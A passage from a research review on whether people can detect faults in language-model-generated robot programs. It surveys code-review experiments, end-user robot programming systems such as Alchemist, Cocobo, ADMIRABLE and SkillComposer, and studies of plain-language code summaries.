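Readers can find more omissions if they keep track of the state of the robot and its surroundings. In the cube program, they would notice that the gripper is empty when it reaches the green cube. This works less well when the missing step concerns the exact path of a movement. In *HuGo* (2026), where language models write code for humanoid robots, the programs often moved the hands straight to the width of a box without first leaving space around it, and the hands brushed against its sides. To notice this in the code, a reader would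 have to picture the path of both hands and know the size of the box.

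## How well do people find faults by reading code?

Most measurements of how well people find faults by reading code come from ordinary software, such as invoice calculators and web forms. They are only a rough guide to how well someone would check a generated robot program. That person has to understand the code, find the fault and judge its physical consequences. These are separate abilities, and the software studies test only some of them. In the drone program with the wrong angle unit, someone could understand what each line calculates without noticing the unit, or notice it without realising that the drone could hit something.

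### Beginners often read what they expect

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well beginners understand code written by a language model. Each of 32 Northeastern University students, whose only completed computing course was an introduction to Python, worked on five tasks. The study reused some problems and requests from *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Guha and colleagues, 2024), in which 120 beginners wrote requests for code.

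Each task began with a description of a small function, such as one that reverses the spelling of every word in a list and then sorts the list. The student predicted what the function should return for three inputs, then saw a program written by Code Llama, a model from Meta, and predicted what that program would actually return for the same inputs. Half the programs were wrong. To pass either part, a student had to get all three outputs right.

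The students passed 95 of the 160 tasks (59 percent) when they worked from the description, but only 52 (32.5 percent) when they worked from the code. In 55 cases, a student understood the description but failed on the code.

Students did significantly worse when the program was wrong. One faulty version of the word function reverses the words, sorts them, and reverses them again. For "cat" and "dog", it returns "dog" and "cat" instead of the correct "god" and "tac". A student who assumes that the program works will give the correct answer to the task, not what the code returns. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. The researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. That is plausible, but some students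 may have been unable to follow the code and guessed from the description.

The students' own comments support both explanations. Three said that they had assumed the code would do what the description said. Many more described trouble with reading it:

- Eighteen students met features of Python that they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word.
- Thirteen didn't understand a library function, such as `join`.
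- Seven had trouble with a basic concept. One of them thought that a function which calls itself must be a mistake.
- Fourteen remarked on the style, which often differed from what their course had taught.

Comments in the code made no measurable difference, and neither did loops, although a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

The 32.5 percent measures comprehension. Zi and colleagues did not ask the students to accept or reject a program, and none of the programs could hurt anyone, so the figure does not directly measure how often a beginner would notice unsafe behaviour. Readers can find a fault even when they fail to understand the program. Sixteen students reported that they had recognised a program as wrong without being able to predict its output, and ten of them could point to the place where it departed from the description. Still, these students had completed a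 full course. Many end users have never read any Python, and it would be surprising if they did better.

### What do trained reviewers find?

Researchers usually measure fault-finding by planting the faults themselves, so that they know how many there are. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, did this with 35 students, academics and software developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with help from a chatbot running the language model Qwen3-32B. The researchers then changed details of the working programs, for example a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find the changes by reading. The participants also searched a program they had never seen, shown with a description of its task.

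In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave longer programs to 29 developers with industry experience. No language model had written these programs, and the developers could run them as well as read them.

Two online experiments were about security. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, planted one vulnerability in a program that manages employees' vacations. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two in a program that registers website users. Most participants in both experiments worked as software developers.

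| Code and reviewers | Planted faults per program | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues: own code, 35 people | 4 | 88.5% |
| Same people, code written with the chatbot | 4 | 80% |
| Same people, unfamiliar code | 5 | 66.9% |
| Tufano and colleagues: 75 to 528 lines, 24 reviews without a machine's help | 1 to 7 | 50% (median) |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021: 137 lines, 80 people | 1 (database attack) | 65% |
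| Same experiment: 145 lines, 66 other people | 1 (unchecked number) | 21% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022: 160 lines, 33 people without special instructions | 2 | 3% and 21% |

(The 2021 paper prints 18 percent for the unchecked number, but 14 of 66 people found it, which is 21 percent.)

In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the reviewers decided for themselves when they had finished. On average, they spent about two minutes reviewing their own code and just over four reviewing the unfamiliar program.

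For someone checking a robot program before its first run, the 66.9 percent for unfamiliar code is probably a better guide than the 80 percent for code written with the chatbot. That person has typed a one-sentence request and tested nothing, whereas the participants who wrote code with the chatbot had worked on the task for almost 15 minutes on average, and their code had passed a set of tests before the researchers changed it. Participants who had copied more of the chatbot's lines, or had pasted the task description into the chat instead of writing their own request, took longer to find each fault.

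Even 66.9 percent may be too optimistic, because the participants knew that the program contained faults and had no other task than to find them. The median of 50 percent from Tufano and colleagues is also hard to apply to dangerous faults, because between two thirds and three quarters of their planted problems were things like duplicated code or a misleading comment, which would not have stopped the program from working.

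Two versions of the vacation program each have a vulnerability caused by a missing input check. In one, text from the user goes straight into a database command, so an attacker can type in a command of their own. This is SQL injection, a standard textbook example. In the other, the program accepts a whole number without checking its range, so a user can gain an advantage by entering a negative one. People found the SQL injection three times as often as the unchecked number. A speed or coordinate that a robot program passes on without checking its range looks much more like the unchecked number.

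False alarms are less well documented. Oertel's participants marked 134 places in the unfamiliar program, of which 17 (12.7 percent) were sound, compared with 3 of 127 in their own code and 4 of 116 in the chatbot's code. Braz and colleagues scored only whether a participant found the vulnerability. Tufano and colleagues had the reviewers' additional remarks rated for severity, but did not count how many were wrong. Every program in these experiments contained at least one fault, so the results do not show how often a reviewer would reject a program with no faults, which anyone relying on a person to approve or stop robot programs would need to know.

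### Does experience, a checklist or a second reader help?

Instructions about what to look for made the largest difference to what reviewers found. In the 2022 experiment, only one of the 33 developers without special instructions noticed that the program wrote passwords into an error log, and seven noticed that it protected passwords with an outdated method. The researchers asked 41 other developers to look for security problems, and 19 of them found the password in the log and 25 found the outdated method.

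Checklists added little to this. Braz and colleagues gave one group 22 questions about security and another group seven questions tailored to the program. Both lists included questions that pointed to the planted vulnerabilities, but neither group did significantly better than the people with the plain instruction. Earlier experiments summarised in their paper had mixed results. In one with students, a checklist halved the number of false alarms. Others found no significant difference, including *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009).

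A warning helps less if the reader doesn't know what the fault looks like. After participants reviewed the vacation program, Braz and colleagues told them that it contained a vulnerability and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Eight people explained afterwards that they had mistaken another bug for the vulnerability. Asking the reader of a robot program to "check the unit of every angle" should therefore work better than asking them to "check the code", but this is a guess from security research.

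Labelling code as written by a language model may affect reviewers less than giving them an instruction. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as generated by a language model. The participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent where the code was complex, but their eyes moved in jumps as large as those on unlabelled passages, which the researchers take as a sign that they were no more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers deliberately didn't score how many the participants found, so it remains unknown whether the extra time helped.

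Years of experience are a poor predictor of who will find faults. They made no significant difference to detection in the study by Tufano and colleagues or in the vacation experiment. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, people with more years in the profession needed slightly longer per fault, while those who rated their own programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 37 percent less time. How often someone had reviewed code in the past year and whether they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code did predict success in the vacation experiment. Specific experience can also matter. The only developer who found the password in the log without a hint worked at a bank, where staff regularly received warnings about this mistake.

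A second reader should help, because people overlook different things. When three developers reviewed the same number-conversion program for Tufano and colleagues without a machine's help, they raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented. The researchers did not test pairs of reviewers, but the figures from the vacation program allow a rough calculation. If 79 percent of people miss the unchecked number, two people chosen at random who review the program separately will both miss it in about 62 percent of cases (0.79 × 0.79). At least one of them will find it in about 38 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for a single reviewer.

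A second reader helps only if they don't start from the first one's notes. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a ChatGPT review that covered, on average, 42 percent of the planted problems. These developers' final reviews covered a median of 50 percent, the same as those of developers who started without a review. They kept most of ChatGPT's remarks and concentrated on the lines it had commented on. The researchers therefore suggest showing reviewers the machine's comments only after they have submitted their own.

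Human reviewers and language models seem to notice different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 real code changes. The model found only 10 percent of the problems that people had raised, but about 40 percent of its additional comments pointed to something meaningful. Both studies used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so the percentages are probably out of date. But a better model won't necessarily change the developers' habit of staying close to the list they received.

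### What carries over to robot programs?

Robot programs are often short, which should make them easier to check than the code in these studies. The apple loop, for example, has only two lines. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), summarizing earlier research, explains that reviewing code puts a heavy load on working memory, especially when a change spans several files or the parts of a fault lie far apart. A reader can keep a whole ten-line program in mind, but this advantage disappears if the model has written a tree of functions that call each other. Readers can also miss faults in short programs. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, each program was a single method, and readers still missed a third of the faults in the unfamiliar one.

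Descriptive names help too. A beginner who has never seen `[::-1]` can still make sense of `put_first_on_second`. But 13 of the 32 students had trouble with library functions that any Python manual explains, and a robot's library functions are explained only in its own documentation. A clear name can also hide a problem, as `obj_in_gripper` did in the Coke can program.

The person who made the request also has the advantage of knowing what they wanted. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 practitioners used the request printed above the code in their review, either as a requirement to check against or as background. However, the beginners in the study by Zi and colleagues also knew what the program should do, and most of them at some point thought the code did that when it did something else. Someone who has just asked a robot to put the cup down gently may well assume that a line makes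 the movement gentle when it only gives a height.

The strongest reason to expect lower detection rates for robot code is that nearly all the planted faults in these studies were text faults. Braz and colleagues made sure that readers could find either vulnerability in the vacation program, and work out how someone could exploit it, from the visible code alone. Oertel and colleagues made changes, such as reversing a condition or putting a number off by one, that contradicted the task description next to the code. Robot programs can also contain scene faults, which even a skilled reader cannot find in the text.

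Units lie somewhere in between. One of the files in the study by Khojah and colleagues contains a function called `celsius_to_kelvin`, with a comment that describes it as a conversion to Fahrenheit. A reader can see the contradiction because both units are written in the file. In the drone program, neither `get_yaw` nor `current_yaw` has "degrees" in its name, so there is no contradiction to see. If the function were named `get_yaw_degrees`, many programmers would probably question the use of its result inside a cosine. Coordinate frames are harder to clarify through naming, since a name like `x` doesn't show whether the axis points to the right or away from the robot.

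Machine reviewers can miss bugs when the text lacks the knowledge needed to find them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's language model, found five textbook bugs in every run, including an off-by-one error and a wrong rule for leap years. Detection of bugs that required knowledge of the program's field ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the function and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five reviews of it, Claude criticised an assumption about sorting instead and declared the implementation correct. Reviewers who find something to criticise may stop looking for the fault that matters. The experiment was tiny and involved no people, but the eight developers who mistook another bug for the vulnerability made a similar error.

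None of these studies measured whether people can judge the physical consequences of a fault. The closest evidence is a side result from Tufano and colleagues, who asked two developers, with 16 and 7 years of programming experience, to rate the severity of problems from one to three. Both read a written description of each problem, so they didn't have to find it themselves. Their agreement was 0.315, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rarely gave opposite ratings, but they often differed by one point. The problems were in small programs, such as a noughts-and-crosses game and a stopwatch. In robot code, the severity of a wrong number also depends on the weight of the arm, what it is holding and who is standing nearby.

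The person who is best at finding a fault is not always the one who can tell how much it matters. For example, a programmer may notice that an angle is in the wrong unit but not know that someone usually works on the side the robot would move toward. The operator knows this but can't read the code well enough to find the fault.

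## What have studies of people programming robots with language models found?

Several research groups have watched people program robots through a language model. They mainly studied whether people could get the robot to do a task and how easy they found it, so they recorded only in passing how people checked the code. Their reports contain some useful observations, such as who opened the code and who accepted a program on trust. But none of them planted faults in the programs and counted how many people found them, so their studies don't measure how often people find faults in robot code.

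### Who opens the code?

In *Alchemist*, Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared five graduate students in robotics with five novices, who were graduate students or postdocs in biology, chemistry and biophysics. Each participant used a chat window to have GPT-4 write programs for a robot to pour the contents of graduated cylinders into a beaker. The task imitated preparing a medium for growing cultures, with beads instead of chemicals and plastic instead of glass.

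The Alchemist system shows the chat, a terminal for running programs, and a 3D view in which users can preview the robot's actions. After GPT-4 writes a program, the chat displays an explanation, but users have to click a button that opens an editor to see the code. The researchers hid the editor so that users wouldn't feel overwhelmed. The novices knew it was there because everyone had first completed a training task that used all of the system's functions.

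In the main task, four of the five roboticists opened the editor and edited the code themselves. One of the five novices opened it. Four novices had errors to fix, and all of them, including the one who had opened the editor, asked GPT-4 to fix them. The fifth novice had no errors but said troubleshooting would have been difficult: "I lack the confidence to examine the code".

Each group ran into nine errors, which the researchers sorted into the types that Chen and Huang described in 2023. Three novices and one roboticist had factual or physical errors, which Python doesn't report. The published table gives the types of error and how each person debugged, but not whether people noticed a problem in the explanation, in the preview or when the robot moved.

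Many failures came from the vision system and the motion planner rather than the code, so even an expert reading those programs would have approved them. One novice complained that the robot kept knocking things over.

Karli and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for firm conclusions about how experience affects people's use of such a system. Four of the novices finished a robot task without ever looking at the program. The roboticists may have opened the editor only after something had gone wrong, so the study doesn't show that they found more faults by looking.

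### Flowcharts and blocks instead of code

If end users avoid code, a system can give them something easier to read. In *Cocobo*, Ge, Dai and colleagues (2024) tried flowcharts with 16 people aged 16 to 30 who had limited programming experience. The participants programmed a Temi, a mobile service robot, using five commands that let it respond to a wake word, go to a named place, say something, ask something, and detect a person in front of it. None of the commands sets a speed or a force, so the participants had little opportunity to write a dangerous program.

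The user first describes the task in a chat, and the system lists its interpretation of the task. Once the user confirms the list, GPT-4 produces the code, an explanation and a flowchart. The boxes in the flowchart describe the robot's behaviour in ordinary words instead of parameters. Users can change the program by rearranging the boxes, rewriting their text or sending another chat message. In the study, they could also run the program on the real robot at any time.

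All 16 participants completed the three tasks, though six needed more than the allotted time. In interviews, 12 called the flowchart an intuitive way to represent the program, and Ge and colleagues report that it was particularly useful for verification. Three people found it hard to use without basic programming knowledge. One of them, who had also praised the flowchart's detail, said after an update, "I'm not sure where it made changes". Someone inspecting the program who can't find the change has to check the whole flowchart again or trust that the rest is still the same.

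Cocobo also has a function called Magic Debug, which explains any boxes the user selects and lets them ask questions. Only four people used it, and the others didn't think they needed it. These findings describe what people liked, but they don't show how many errors people noticed in the flowchart and how many only after the robot had done the wrong thing.

A language model also draws the flowchart from the code, so the flowchart can be wrong. A user might check every box correctly and still approve code that does something different from what the flowchart shows. Ge and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and they acknowledge that they did not compare the code, flowchart and text in depth.

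Gargioni and Fogli (2024), in *Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks*, describe a system that avoids most of this problem. They object to Microsoft's procedure because it assumes the user can understand the generated code. In their system, ChatGPT turns the request into a structured description of the task, and ordinary software converts the description into Blockly, Google's system of program blocks that fit together like puzzle pieces. The user checks the blocks and can move or replace them. A fixed template then generates the robot's instructions from these same blocks, so if ChatGPT misunderstood the request, the mistake is in the blocks the user sees.

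The blocks still leave out some details. Before programming, the user must define each object, such as a highlighter, by taking a photo and entering the gripping force and the height from which the arm approaches. The program refers to the highlighter, and the software looks up these values in a database when the program runs. Someone who checks only that the robot will pick up the highlighter and put it in the box won't notice if the force is too high.

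### What happened when non-programmers checked the blocks?

The 2024 paper didn't include a user study, but Gargioni's *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare* reports two studies of related systems. The first, in September 2023, tested PRAISE, a version for preparing personalised medicines that has a chat and a graphical form but doesn't use Blockly. Nine people from the pharmaceutical field took part by video call and said aloud what they were thinking. They defined a preparation in the chat, then opened it in the graphical interface, where they were told to check that all the details were correct.

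In one small incident, three participants had named an action "Mixing", which was also the name of a step in the preparation. When the chat confirmed that it would use the Mixing action for the Mixing step, they noticed the ambiguity and looked at a side panel that showed the current preparation. One of them concluded that the entry was correct. The odd wording of the confirmation made them suspicious, and a second representation of the same task helped them settle the question. But there was no fault to find, so the incident is little evidence of how they would have handled a real one.

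The participants' ratings of PRAISE's dependability fell in the "excellent" range of the questionnaire's benchmark, but none of the five tasks involved running a robot. The participants never saw whether a robot would follow their instructions, so they can only have been rating the interface.

The second study tested ADMIRABLE, which uses Blockly and adds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its workspace. In *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins*, Gargioni describes three ways users can check a program. The chat gives them a summary to confirm, the blocks show the structure of the task, and the digital twin shows the movement. The simulator has no real sensors, so users must specify whether a condition, such as a camera signal, is true or false during the simulated run.

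Twelve people without any background in computer science, robotics or artificial intelligence worked through five tasks in about 45 minutes. In the last task, they watched their program in the simulator and then on a real robot arm. The written instructions told them when to look at the blocks and the simulation, so it is unclear how many would have checked without a reminder. Even so, Gargioni observed several difficulties:

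- Two participants accepted suggestions from the chat without fully checking them. Both said something like "I trust it, the system knows more than me".
- One of those two also assumed that the checkbox for the simulated condition didn't matter.
- Two others could see the number in the repeat block but didn't know whether a 2 meant two or three repetitions.

The checkbox matters because each simulated run shows only one outcome. In one task, the robot had to put a blue flask in a collector if the camera sent a signal, and a yellow flask in a box if it didn't. A user who ignored the checkbox could approve the program after seeing only one of these actions. The question about the repeat block shows that blocks can also hide library faults.

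Blocks therefore solve part of the problem by removing Python's syntax, but the user still has to understand loops and conditions and be willing to check them.

### Seeing the function calls after the run

In *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026), only software checks each program before it runs. When a user sends a request, a language model writes a program as a list of function calls. A second model judges whether the program does what the user asked, and a conventional checker verifies that the functions and parameters are valid. The first model gets up to five attempts. An accepted program runs immediately in a simulation, and the chat displays the functions the program used and a plain-language summary only after the run.

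Twelve people aged 23 to 67, all with beginner-level experience or less in programming and robotics, tested the system on a simulated care robot. They used it to rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed a virtual person. Each participant also did these tasks with a simpler version, which had the same screen but ran the first model's program without the checks. The participants could not inspect a program before it ran, so they had to find errors by watching the simulation.

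The feeding task often required small corrections near the end of the robot's movement. Eight of the 12 participants completed it with the full system and nine with the simpler one. In the simulator, a slightly misplaced fork does no harm and the user can send another request, but a real robot could injure the person it was feeding before the user finished typing a correction.

Participants used an average of 1.9 requests to rearrange the objects in the full system, compared with 5.8 in the simpler one. Woods and Seifi count this as an improvement, and 11 of the 12 participants preferred the full system. But each extra request gave the user a chance to look at the table before the robot continued. When a single request covers the whole task, the robot can do much more before anyone notices a problem.

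SkillComposer also changes its function library while people use it. It looks for sequences that recur in accepted programs and combines them into new functions, such as `hand_object_to_user`. A language model names and describes these functions, and the system recomputes the set after every accepted program. The resulting summaries are shorter, but the user has to trust that `hand_object_to_user` does what its name suggests. A function the user remembers from earlier in the session may also have been replaced.

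### 226 students and two models

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026) had 226 participants, almost four times as many as the other user studies combined. They were master's students in robotics and mechanical engineering at Delft University of Technology and were new only to instructing robots through language models, so they probably understood coordinates and routes better than most end users.

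During ten workshops, the students used their phones to write instructions for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot had to cross a floor of 13 by 7 squares, some containing obstacles, and visit three checkpoints. A language model turned each instruction into a list of `move_to_cell` commands or refused if it couldn't find a route. The students could not revise their instructions after sending them. Dicke later ran the collected instructions again under controlled conditions, and a scoring program identified every plan that went through an obstacle, left the floor or moved diagonally.

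Dicke compared two Google models that are now old. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answers directly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate text to work through a problem before it answers. The results for the first task were:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Reached all checkpoints without breaking a rule | 22.0% | 51.5% |
| Planned a route through an obstacle | 61.0% | 31.7% |
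| Refused to plan a route | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The reasoning model was clearly safer, but almost a third of its plans would still have led to a collision. Dicke concludes that it tended to refuse rather than produce an unsafe plan. The first task's results give little support for this, because the model planned a collision about six times as often as it refused. On the hardest task, which had a fourth checkpoint, a fixed order and a ban on visiting any square twice, refusals rose to 15.9 percent and the success rate fell to 22 percent.

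The difference between the models may also be due to how students wrote their instructions. Dicke reports that both models received the same instructions, but warns elsewhere in the thesis that students may have written different kinds for each model. With Flash-Lite, instructions that gave at least three coordinates succeeded in 38.1 percent of cases, compared with 13.6 percent for those that stated only the goal. The reasoning model didn't benefit from such detail on the first task, but did on the hardest one.

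All these figures describe instructions and plans, so the study tests prompts and models more than reviewing skill. The scoring program found the collisions, so the students did not have to.

Dicke's system drew the planned route on a map as a yellow dashed line and kept the controls locked until an operator confirmed that the route was safe. The original *Code as Policies* demonstration had no such enforced approval. But the operator saw the route after the scoring program had evaluated it, and Dicke analysed the plans, not the operator's decisions, so the results cannot show how many unsafe routes the operator would have stopped without the program's help.

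### Why can't success rates or usability scores replace a detection rate?

A high success rate can come from a better model, a better checker or a second attempt, even if the user never looks at the program. SkillComposer shows this clearly because the same 12 people used the same screen with both versions. Six managed to rearrange the objects with the simpler version and 11 with the full version. They did better because the software produced better programs, not because they had become much better at finding faults.

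Success rates also leave out errors that people corrected after a run. Every participant in the Cocobo study completed all three tasks, but they could try a program on the robot, see what went wrong and change it. If a robot swings its arm through the place where someone is standing and then completes the task on the second attempt, the task still counts as a success.

A reviewer who approves everything can appear accurate if most of the programs are sound. Suppose 95 out of 100 programs are safe. Someone who approves all 100 without reading them makes the right decision 95 percent of the time but catches none of the five unsafe programs. This problem gets worse as models improve, because a larger share of programs will succeed no matter what the reviewer does.

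Most of these studies also measured usability, using the System Usability Scale. This questionnaire has ten statements about how easy and pleasant a system is to use, and it gives a score from 0 to 100.

| System and participants | What they could look at before a run | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Alchemist, 5 novices | Explanation, 3D preview, code on request | 56 |
| Alchemist, 5 roboticists | The same | 68.5 |
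| Cocobo, 16 people | Flowchart, explanation | 72.3 |
| SkillComposer, 12 people | No view of the new program | 72.1 |
| Simpler version of SkillComposer, same 12 people | No view of the new program | 61.4 |

(The difference between the two versions of SkillComposer was not statistically significant.)

Cocobo and SkillComposer received almost the same score, although only Cocobo's users could check a program before it ran. Individual scores for Alchemist didn't match the number of errors either. The novice who had no errors gave the system 52.5, while a roboticist who had five gave it 72.5. People may like a system because it saves them work, and reading a program carefully adds work. If a system made people check every parameter, they might well find more faults in its programs but give it a lower score.

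Statements about trust have a similar limitation. The ADMIRABLE participants who said the system knew more than they did may have been right about that program. To find out whether their trust was justified, a researcher would have to give them both trustworthy and untrustworthy programs.

### How could researchers measure detection?

In a suitable experiment, people would read a request and a generated program, then approve or reject the program before the robot moves. Some programs would be sound, and others would contain one planted fault that could hurt someone or damage something. The reviewers shouldn't know whether a program is faulty, unlike the participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues.

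The planted faults should include text faults, library faults and scene faults, and some of them should be missing lines instead of wrong ones.

Before the experiment, the researchers would run each program in a simulator and use the execution trace to confirm that the fault has the intended dangerous effect. They would also have to confirm that the sound programs are safe. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly reports an accidental fault would be scored as raising a false alarm.

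The reviewers should include end users, people who can program but don't know robots, and people who program robots regularly. One group could see only the code, another the code with the library's documentation, a third a set of blocks, and a fourth the findings of automatic critics like those in *RoboCritics*. To keep the comparison fair, every group would judge the same programs, and no reviewer would judge both the sound and the faulty version of a program.

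Reviewers should mark where they see a problem and describe what the robot would do, because a simple yes or no doesn't show whether they rejected a program for the right reason. Their answers would also separate people who can't find a fault from those who notice it but don't realise it is dangerous.

The researchers would need to report false alarms along with the detection rate. Suppose two people each review 100 programs, of which 10 are faulty. The first finds eight of the faulty programs but also rejects 54 of the 90 sound ones. The second finds six and rejects nine sound ones. The first reviewer has the higher detection rate, but only 8 of their 62 rejections (13 percent) are justified, compared with 6 of the second reviewer's 15 (40 percent). Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm a missed fault could do and how much work it takes to recheck a sound program.

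Such an experiment needs more people than most of these studies had. If 16 people each judged one faulty program and half of them found the fault, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 60 percent from one of 80 percent, researchers would need roughly 80 independent judgements of faulty programs in each group. Having each person judge several programs would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who checks one program carefully tends to check the others carefully too.

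The Delft workshops show that researchers can recruit enough people, at least among students. Dicke's system would suit a pilot study because it already has a supply of safe and unsafe plans and a program that identifies the collisions. Half the students could see a list of `move_to_cell` commands next to the map, and the other half could see the same route drawn on the map. Each student would approve or reject the plan before seeing its score. A robot on a grid is a much easier case than an arm working near people, but the pilot would produce a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for generated plans without putting anyone at risk.

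## Does a plain-language summary help a non-programmer check the program?

Most end users can't read Python, so a plain-language summary may be the only description of the program they can check before the robot moves. But the summary may not match the code, and even if it does, the reader may overlook the fault it describes. Researchers have studied both problems, but mostly for spreadsheets and formal rules.

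### Ways to write a summary

The easiest way to produce a summary is to ask a language model to describe the code freely. Ordinary software can also fill in a template that has a ready-made sentence for each function, with gaps for the parameters. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes grounded abstraction matching, which restates the program in wording that the user could send back as a new request to get the same program.

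For the *Code as Policies* program that moves a red block "a bit to the right", the three methods might produce these texts:

- Free description: "The robot moves the red block slightly to the right."
- Template: "Add 0.1 to the first coordinate of 'red block'. Pick up 'red block' and put it down at that point."
- Grounded abstraction matching: "Put the red block 0.1 to the right of where it is now."

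The free description repeats the user's vague wording and leaves out the number the model generated for it. The template and the grounded version both give the number, but to understand the template, the reader has to know which way the first coordinate points. With the grounded version, a user who thinks the distance is too great can change it to 0.05 and send the sentence again. None of the texts gives a unit, because the code doesn't contain one.

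### Two summaries of the omelette program

The amount of detail matters as well. A summary of the omelette program by its goal could read:

> The robot makes an omelette. It takes eggs from the fridge, cracks them into a bowl, pours oil and eggs into a pan on the stove, and cooks them.

A summary by step, with the values that the program passes to each function, is longer:

1. Look up the positions of the fridge, bowl, pan, stove and oil.
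2. Go to the fridge's position. Pick up "eggs".
3. Go to the bowl's position. Use "eggs".
4. Go to the pan's position. Pick up "pan". Use "pan".
5. Go to "oil". Pick up "oil".
6. Go to the pan's position from step 1. Use "oil".
7. Go to "bowl". Pick up "bowl".
8. Go to the pan's position from step 1. Use "bowl".
9. Go to the stove's position. Use "stove".
10. Display "Enjoy your omelette!" and stop.

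The first summary doesn't show that the stove stays on, and "cooks them" suggests that the robot waits for the eggs and then turns the stove off. The second summary shows that nothing happens after step 9 except a message. It also shows that the robot returns to the pan's old position, and that steps 5 and 7 use a name where the other steps use a position.

The second summary doesn't mention that the robot switches the stove on. The code only calls `use_item("stove")`, and the words "Turn on the stove" are in a comment that ChatGPT added. If a template ignores comments, the reader has to guess what "use" means. Including them lets the reader follow the program, but the comments describe what the model intended, which may differ from what `use_item` does. A summary could include the comment and label it as the model's.

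Neither text shows whether the robot lets go of the oil before it picks up the bowl, or where the pan is. A final line such as "When the program ends, the stove is on" would probably help an end user more than any of the ten steps. To write that line, the software would need information about what every library function changes in the kitchen.

### What did marketing professionals find?

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well people find flaws when they see only a description of the code. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least once a month, and had no professional experience in programming or data science. In the first survey, ten of them judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a fictional television company. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 wrote and ran the code, then described its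 methods and results.

Virk and Liu took several steps to keep the participants alert. A highlighted note with each task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings. The three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and all ten people missed some that Virk and Liu call safety-critical. (In this study, the term means that a flaw could lead to a bad business decision.)

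A lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain this. Of the 79 flaws the participants identified, 72.2 percent involved technical content, so they could criticise unfamiliar methods to some extent. But they also missed flaws in their own field. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the season. In another task, the AI looked for the best way to increase sales but considered only values within the range the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more on advertising than before is an obvious idea.

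Participants noticed mistakes in the text more often than omissions. For example, when the AI added new variables to help predict sales, nobody named one that was missing. This suggests that a summary won't make missing lines in a robot program easy to notice either.

Some objections were wrong. For example, one manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it. Virk and Liu don't report how often such false alarms occurred, and all of the analyses were flawed.

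For the second survey, Virk and Liu recruited 18 people and presented the descriptions as clearly separated steps. For four of the eight tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to every decision the AI had made, such as a different way to measure the model's error.

The steps made a large difference for only one flaw. The task was to find out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey and four of the nine who saw both the steps and the alternatives.

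With groups this small, the improvement could be due to chance. If the format made no difference, a gap as large as the one between eight of nine and five of ten would still occur about one time in seven. Virk and Liu also had the AI generate new responses for the second survey, so the format wasn't the only thing that changed.

In three tasks, people found more flaws without the alternatives, possibly because the alternatives were technical while the flaws were simple. In four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though these flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing the alternatives may have made people think harder in general, but they consider this early evidence.

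Home users may be better at checking a robot's omelette program than these professionals were at checking a sales model, because cracking an egg is easier to picture than a mean squared error. However, home users usually get no warning about each program and no bonus for finding a fault.

The participants also had better descriptions than a robot's user would get. Virk and Liu checked every description and corrected it where necessary to make it accurate and complete. A robot system that writes a summary for each new request has nobody to check and correct it. Its users would face the same difficulty as the marketing professionals, and the summary itself might also be wrong.

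### A description that also works as a command

Liu and colleagues built grounded abstraction matching into Excel. The user types a request, Codex writes Python code, and the spreadsheet shows the result along with a list of steps in ordinary words. The user never sees the code but can edit the steps and send them back.

In one example, a journalist wants the average length of each astronaut's missions. The program divides the hours each astronaut spent in space by the number of times "STS", the label for space shuttle flights, appears in their list of missions. For astronauts who flew only on other spacecraft, it divides by zero and leaves the cell empty. The plain-language description includes the phrase "divided by count 'STS' from column Missions", so the journalist can see the mistake and change the step so that it counts the commas in the list and adds one.

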